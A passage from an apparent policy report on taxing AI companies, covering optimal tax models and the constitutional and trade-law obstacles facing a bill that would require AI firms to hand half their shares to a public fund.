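*maximum wage tax revenue ÷ output = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε × (1 − α))*

Here *α* is the share of income that goes to capital, now about a third, and *ε* measures how strongly people reduce their work when taxes rise. If *ε* is 0.5, the maximum is 50% of output today. It would fall to about 18% if capital's share rose to 80%, and to about 5% if that share rose to 95%. *Position* uses this result to argue for a token tax. But Korinek and Lockwood conclude that governments should rely mainly on taxing consumption in general, including the tokens that people consume.

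A stronger argument for a specific charge is that it can change how companies use AI. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) lists harms that a general profit tax would not discourage, including local environmental damage, the displacement of workers and artists, and risks from rapid development. It adds that AI taxes could pay for regulators. A charge meant to discourage a harm has to target that harm. A tax on data centers' electricity, for example, gives operators a reason to use less of it, while public ownership of a company's shares gives the company little extra reason to do so.

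Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz have also argued that taxing technology that replaces workers can encourage companies to develop technology that helps workers instead. According to Korinek and Lockwood, this works only while human labor still has substantial economic value. If AI systems owned most capital and used it for their own purposes, taxes on human wages and spending would miss most of the economy, and a direct tax on AI's capital would become the main source of revenue. In Korinek and Lockwood's simplest model, the best tax rate is about 4%, the rate at which people are commonly thought to discount the future.

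*Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) gives a reason to tax AI much sooner. Its model includes manual workers, office and other "cognitive" workers, ordinary machinery and AI. In the model, it is best to start taxing AI when cognitive workers begin to consider switching to manual jobs. This is a kind of trigger, but it doesn't depend on company revenue or total unemployment. A government could apply it by tracking the pay gap between the two groups and the number of cognitive workers retraining for manual jobs, such as accountants training as electricians.

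## Constitutional limits and trade disputes

The Congressional Research Service noted in August 2026 that if the Sanders bill made companies hand over half their shares, the companies or their shareholders might challenge the law as unconstitutional. No court is known to have ruled on a federal tax that companies must pay in their own shares, so judges would have to work from older cases about raisins, oyster shells, oil and coal.

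### Tax or taking

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation." Taxes don't require compensation, so a court ruling on the Sanders bill could depend on whether judges accept that it imposes a tax.

The most threatening precedent is *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). Under a 1937 farm law meant to keep markets stable, in some years raisin growers had to give part of their crop to a government committee, free of charge. The share was 47% in 2002–03 and 30% in 2003–04. Growers received any proceeds left after the committee sold the raisins and covered its costs, and in one of those years nothing was left. Marvin and Laura Horne refused and turned away the trucks sent for their raisins. The government fined them about $480,000, the value of the missing raisins, plus a penalty of just over $200,000.

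The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the Hornes. Eight of the nine justices agreed that the program took property, because growers lost ownership of actual raisins. The program was a taking even though a limit on raisin sales might have been lawful and cost growers just as much, and even though they could have grown something else.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), which appeared shortly before the bill, argues that taking half a company's shares is plainly confiscation. If calling a seizure a "tax" were enough to avoid paying compensation, the government could take over a house and call it a tax payable in land-use rights. Sanders also wants control of the companies, and control over how property is used is a central part of owning it.

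The best answer is that no shareholder would lose a share. Bearer-Friend and Polcz point out in *Sharing the Algorithm*, the article behind the bill, that new shares dilute the old ones without confiscating them. Unlike the Hornes' raisins, which existed before the government claimed them, the fund's shares would not exist until the company issued them. Still, half the ownership and half the votes would pass from existing shareholders to the government, and a judge may care more about that than about when the shares were created.

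Defenders also have a precedent for taxes paid in goods. In *Leonard & Leonard v. Earle* (1929), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a Maryland law that required oyster packers to give the state 10% of their empty shells, or the equivalent in money if the state preferred. Maryland needed the shells to rebuild its oyster beds. The Court reasoned that the state could have charged the same value in cash, and that the result for the packer was "not materially different."

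Bearer-Friend and Polcz rely on this case in their later defense of the bill but do not mention *Horne*. The omission is serious because the justices in *Horne* considered the oyster case and distinguished it. "Raisins are not like oysters," they wrote, since raisins are private property and the oysters had been public. The Sanders bill's claim that AI is "a public resource" could help the comparison to oysters, but not much, because Maryland had legal control of the oysters in its waters and no law makes the United States the owner of AI models.

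Under the reasoning of the 1929 opinion, a tax in goods is lawful because the same tax in cash would be. A tax of half a company's shares would therefore be only as lawful as a cash tax of half the company's value.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz think the largest obstacle is whether shares are fungible, meaning interchangeable, as dollars are. They note that financial markets commonly treat listed shares as equivalent to cash. But raisins are interchangeable too, and the government made that argument in *Horne* and lost. Shares in a private company are harder to compare with cash because they have no daily market price.

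The Sanders bill looks less like a taking when judged by three signs that Bearer-Friend and Polcz quote from Glogower (2024). A charge looks like a taking if it falls on a particular person, concerns a particular piece of property, or pays for a particular public purpose. The bill would cover a broad group of companies and could pay for almost anything that helps the public, so only the sign about property clearly applies.

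The challengers probably have the better case as long as companies must hand over shares and cannot choose to pay cash. A win for the challengers would end the plan, because the government would owe just compensation, which is normally the market value of the property. That would be about $7 trillion, more than the government collects in taxes in a year.

Shareholders might have trouble bringing the case themselves. After the government acquired almost 80% of the insurer AIG in 2008 in return for a rescue loan, a large shareholder sued over the dilution. A federal appeals court ruled in 2017 that the claim belonged to AIG.

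Federal law generally requires taxpayers to pay a disputed tax before suing for a refund. Once a company had paid by issuing the shares, directors chosen by the fund would have a say in whether it pursued the suit. The company might do better to refuse, as the Hornes did, and raise the Fifth Amendment as a defense against the penalty.

### Excise or direct tax

If the charge is a tax, the constitutional requirements depend on whether it is direct or indirect. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court described direct taxes as those on people or property, and indirect taxes as those on activities or transactions. Congress must apportion a direct tax among the states by population, although the Sixteenth Amendment exempts income taxes from that rule. An indirect tax, such as an excise, only has to be uniform throughout the country.

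In a dissent in *Moore v. United States*, Justice Thomas (2024) illustrates apportionment with a tax on houses. Two states with equal populations must each pay $100. If one has 100 houses and the other has 10, the tax is $1 per house in the first state and $10 in the second.

Apportionment by state population would make the Sanders plan impossible. Mississippi has just under 1% of the US population, so its share of a $7 trillion fund would be about $60 billion. That money would have to come from AI companies in Mississippi, and there are none.

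The Sanders bill in the U.S. Congress therefore calls its charge an "excise tax" on "systemically important AI activity." The label has some historical support. In 1911 the Supreme Court upheld a 1% tax on corporate profits as an excise on doing business in corporate form. From 1916 Congress also charged corporations a yearly excise for doing business, based on the value of their capital stock. The Sanders bill would measure something close to that value.

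But those were small cash payments, and the stock-based excise was about a tenth of 1% a year, not 50%. The flat 50% rate also has no connection to how much AI business a company does. Challengers would certainly quote the footnote in which Bearer-Friend and Polcz concede that their tax might count as an excise but that "in economic effect" people will probably see it as a property tax.

A broader defense is that few taxes should count as direct. When the Court upheld an unapportioned tax on carriages in 1796, three justices suggested that direct taxes might include only taxes on land and fixed taxes on each person. Glogower argues that the Court should return to a narrow reading because a broad one would obstruct Congress's taxing power in a way the apportionment rule was never meant to.

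*Moore* gives little indication that the Court will do so. The case concerned a one-time tax in 2017 on Americans who owned shares in certain foreign companies. Charles and Kathleen Moore paid $14,729 on an investment that had never paid them anything. In *Moore v. United States*, the Court upheld the tax 7–2, by SCOTUSblog's count, because the company had received the income and Congress could treat it as belonging to the owners. The majority did not decide whether Congress may tax a gain that nobody has received, such as a rise in a share price. Four justices indicated that it may not, at least without apportionment.

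That open question would not determine whether the Sanders bill is constitutional, because the bill does not tax income and would apply even to companies with no profit. It matters more for ITEP's proposal to tax large gains in wealth as they build up. *Consumption Taxes and the Constitution* (2026) suggests that *Moore* may have ruled out annual wealth taxes, and cites commentators who think a value-added tax would clearly be an excise. The Casar bill taxes the sale and use of AI, so it should also be constitutional as an excise.

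### Singling out one industry

Congress has wide freedom to tax one industry and leave others alone. The leading case is *United States v. Ptasynski* (1983), in which the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the 1980 windfall tax on oil. Congress had exempted oil from parts of northern Alaska, where severe weather and frozen ground could make a well cost 15 times as much as elsewhere. Other producers argued that a tax with a geographic exemption was not uniform throughout the United States, and a judge in Wyoming had struck down the whole tax.

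The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. Congress may tax some things and not similar ones, as long as the tax works the same way wherever the taxed things are found. It may even define what it taxes by geography if it has neutral reasons, as it did in Alaska. A tax on AI companies above a national threshold would easily pass this test, even though most of the money would come from a few states.

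AI developers might have more success with the First Amendment. In another 1983 case, the Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink. The first $100,000 worth was exempt, so in one year only 14 of the state's 388 paid-circulation newspapers owed anything. The justices feared that a government could use such a tax to threaten the press. A developer could argue that its models' answers are speech and that a high revenue threshold singles out the largest speakers.

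This argument has some force against a tax on tokens, because they are often text, but little against a tax on chips or robots. It is also weaker against a law that covers hundreds of companies in several industries. A low threshold would cover more companies, so it could help a little in court, though it is hard to defend on economic grounds.

### Charging for past conduct

Charging AI companies for work they copied years ago would raise the issue of retroactivity. In *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), the Supreme Court considered a 1992 law that made companies pay for retired coal miners' health care. Eastern had stopped mining coal itself in 1965, but the government assigned it more than 1,000 retired miners, at a cost of over $5 million for the first year.

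Five justices ruled for Eastern but disagreed about why. Four considered the law a taking because it imposed a severe burden that Eastern could not have expected and that was out of proportion to the company's past conduct. Justice Anthony Kennedy thought the law was too retroactive to satisfy due process, the Constitution's guarantee of fair treatment. But he and the four dissenters agreed that it was not a taking, because Eastern owed money rather than a specific piece of property. This majority view is a strong reason to design a trigger around a general duty to pay cash.

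AI companies are also in a weaker position than Eastern was. Eastern was charged decades after it had left the coal business, while AI companies still sell models trained on the material they copied.

The Court has allowed tax laws to apply retroactively for short periods. In 1994 it upheld a change to the estate tax that reached back about 14 months. The tax in *Moore* reached back to cover 30 years of company income, according to the Cato Institute. But Steptoe's *Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Transition Tax* notes that the Moores brought only their direct-tax argument to the Supreme Court, so the justices did not approve a 30-year reach.

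If Congress passed a new version of the Sanders bill in mid-2027 and kept the original start date, a company could owe half its shares because of its sales in 2026. The law would reach back only a fairly short time. The bill's finding that oligarchs have "essentially stolen" people's work is riskier, because companies could cite it as evidence that Congress was punishing them without a trial, which the Constitution forbids. The sponsors could remove that sentence without changing the law's effect.

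### Commissioners and the president

The Sanders bill would protect the commissioners who vote the fund's shares from dismissal, but a Supreme Court ruling 11 days after he introduced it put that protection in legal doubt. On 29 June 2026, the Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission for any reason, although the law had protected them in the same words the bill uses.

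The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the 6–3 decision overruled a 1935 precedent. In the majority's view, anyone who exercises executive power must answer to the president. On the same day, the Court upheld similar protections for Federal Reserve governors because of the institution's "distinct historical tradition."

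Sanders's supporters could argue that his commission would not exercise executive power. The Court's three examples of such power were issuing regulations, judging cases and suing on behalf of the United States, and the commission would do none of these. It would manage investments and vote shares, much as a public pension fund does. But it would also use its votes to pursue goals set by Congress, even against the wishes of private owners. If those votes led a company's directors to cancel a product, the company might see little difference between the commission and a regulator.

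Bearer-Friend and Polcz say the commission is modeled on the Federal Reserve, but the Court's exception for the Fed depends on its history, and a fund that owns half the AI industry has no comparable history. The commissioners' protection from removal would probably fail. Judges might then leave the rest of the law in force, which would let the president dismiss any commissioner who would not vote as he wished. The Volokh Conspiracy asks Sanders's supporters whether they would want Trump to control the industry, which the bill could allow after *Slaughter*.

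The Congressional Research Service mentions a supermajority rule as one option. If no more than four of the seven commissioners could belong to one party, requiring five votes would give the other commissioners a veto. The president could still dismiss them, but the commission would then be unable to act. This would prevent the president from using the public's votes, but it would also leave them unused.

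The lists of candidates raise a different issue, because the Constitution has the president nominate senior officials and the Senate confirm them. In 1976 the Supreme Court ruled that congressional leaders could not appoint members of the Federal Election Commission. Under the Sanders bill the president would formally choose, but a congressional leader could submit a list with only one name.

A 2016 law used similar lists for the board that oversees Puerto Rico's finances. The Court upheld that board in 2020 because its members had mainly local duties, which the fund's commissioners would not have. Supporters can reply that Congress often sets qualifications for an office, and that the Senate would still vote on each nominee. Making the lists advisory would remove most of the risk.

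### Stakes the government bargains for

A company that agrees to sell shares to the government has no good claim that the government took them. In August 2025, Intel gave the United States about 10% of its shares in return for $8.9 billion in grants that the government had already awarded but not yet paid. The government also received a warrant for another 5%, which it can use only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip factories.

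Critics doubted that Intel had much choice. *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* (Avi-Yonah, 2026) quotes Steven Rattner, who ran President Obama's rescue of General Motors, as saying such deals "can reasonably be called extortion." Two former heads of the chip grant program argued that the deal could put Intel at a disadvantage, since rivals elsewhere receive subsidies without giving up shares. Avi-Yonah thinks some of the criticism is exaggerated, partly because chipmaking was never a free market. Taiwan's government, for example, has supported the industry's leading company since its creation.

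A bargain is lawful only if the government offers something it is entitled to withhold. In *Horne*, the Court rejected the government's argument that growers gave up raisins in return for the right to sell the rest, because selling ordinary produce is not a benefit the government grants. Officials could therefore ask an AI developer for shares in return for a new subsidy or the use of federal land, but they would have a weak legal case for demanding shares in return for permission to sell a model. The Volokh Conspiracy considers Trump's deals open to legal challenge too, but "less obviously unconstitutional" than the Sanders plan.

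The approach is spreading. Avi-Yonah reports that the government announced $2 billion in stakes in nine quantum-computing companies in May 2026, and the Cato Institute (2026) notes that some congressional Republicans have tried to write such stakes into law. Avi-Yonah goes further and proposes giving the government a "golden share", a special share with powers of control, in leading AI companies. This would help the government regulate the companies but would not by itself pay the public anything.

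Congress could create something close to a compensation trigger by offering money for new data centers to any company that agrees in advance to give the public warrants once the company's value passes a set level. Companies could refuse the money, but the richest, which owe the public most under many of the arguments for payment, could do so most easily.

### Designs with less legal risk

| Design | Main legal objection | Risk |
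|---|---|---|
| Yearly cash tax on future AI sales | Free speech, if it covers mainly text | Low |
| Warrants in return for new federal money | Whether the company had a real choice | Low |
| Charge in dollars that a company may pay in shares | Direct tax, if based on the company's value | Low to moderate |
| Cash charge for work copied years ago | Unfair retroactive law | Moderate |
| Yearly cash tax on a company's value | Direct tax | Moderate to high |
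| Compulsory transfer of half the shares | Taking, and direct tax | High |

Courts rarely strike down a tax because crossing its threshold triggers the full charge at once. A marginal threshold would still help a share tax, because the amount due would rise with a company's AI receipts, making the tax look more like an excise on an activity and less like a tax on owning a company.

Letting companies choose between cash and shares would bring a law closer to Maryland's oyster tax, but only if companies could actually pay in cash. A company could raise cash equal to 2% of its value, but hardly any could raise 50%, so this solution works only for a much smaller charge than Sanders wants.

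### Tariffs in response to digital taxes

The US Constitution does not limit how other countries tax American AI companies, but those countries may face American tariffs. The dispute over digital services taxes, which US officials regard as discriminatory, is a precedent. Under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, the US Trade Representative can investigate a foreign practice and impose tariffs in response.

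The United States targeted France first. In July 2020 it announced tariffs of 25% on $1.3 billion worth of French goods, including handbags and cosmetics, but suspended them before they took effect. In 2021 it did the same with about $2 billion worth of goods from Austria, Britain, India, Italy, Spain and Turkey. It dropped the threats after the countries agreed to replace their taxes with the OECD's Pillar One plan, which never came into force.

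President Trump revived the threats in 2025. On 27 June he broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax, which would have applied to companies' revenue going back to 2022. Canada agreed to drop the tax two days later, the day before the first payments were due.

| Country | Tax | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 3% | Withdrawn in June 2025 |
| India | 2% on online sales, 6% on online advertising | Ended in August 2024 and April 2025 |
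| Turkey | 7.5% | Cut to 5% in 2026 |
| Britain | 2% | Kept, even after a trade deal with the US in May 2025 |
| France, Italy and Spain | 3% | Kept |
| Austria | 5% on online advertising | Kept |

The countries in the last three rows appear to have kept their taxes through 2026. This pattern suggests that a threat works best against a country that depends heavily on American customers. Canada sends about three-quarters of its exported goods to the United States, while European countries sell much more to one another. Canada could also drop its tax more easily because it had not yet collected any revenue that it would need to replace.

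In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that a 1977 emergency powers law does not let the president impose tariffs, which took away Washington's fastest way to retaliate in trade disputes. Section 301 still allows tariffs, but only after an investigation. Trump has also threatened to restrict exports of American chips to countries with digital taxes, which would especially hurt a country trying to build its own AI industry.

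Suppose a country charges 3% on $2 billion of sales by American AI companies and collects $60 million a year. In 2021 the United States aimed to collect about as much in tariffs as the foreign taxes cost American companies. It could match this tax with a 25% tariff on $240 million of the country's goods. The country's government would still have its $60 million, but exporters such as furniture makers or cheese producers might lose American customers. A president who wanted to force the country to withdraw the tax could threaten much larger tariffs.

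A country can make its charge easier to defend by applying it to both domestic and foreign companies, with a threshold low enough to include some domestic ones. But a low threshold would also burden local start-ups, which high thresholds usually protect. Value-added tax, which many countries already charge on AI subscriptions, treats all sellers the same, although Trump has also complained about it. If Congress passed the Casar bill, American officials would find it harder to call a similar foreign tax unreasonable, but they could still object to one that applied only to American companies.

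The Sanders bill could also provoke retaliation against the United States. Japan's SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, would lose half its ownership without payment. A 1953 treaty between the two countries requires just compensation when either takes property from the other's investors. Congress can override a treaty in American law, but Japan could still respond by taxing or restricting American companies in Japan.
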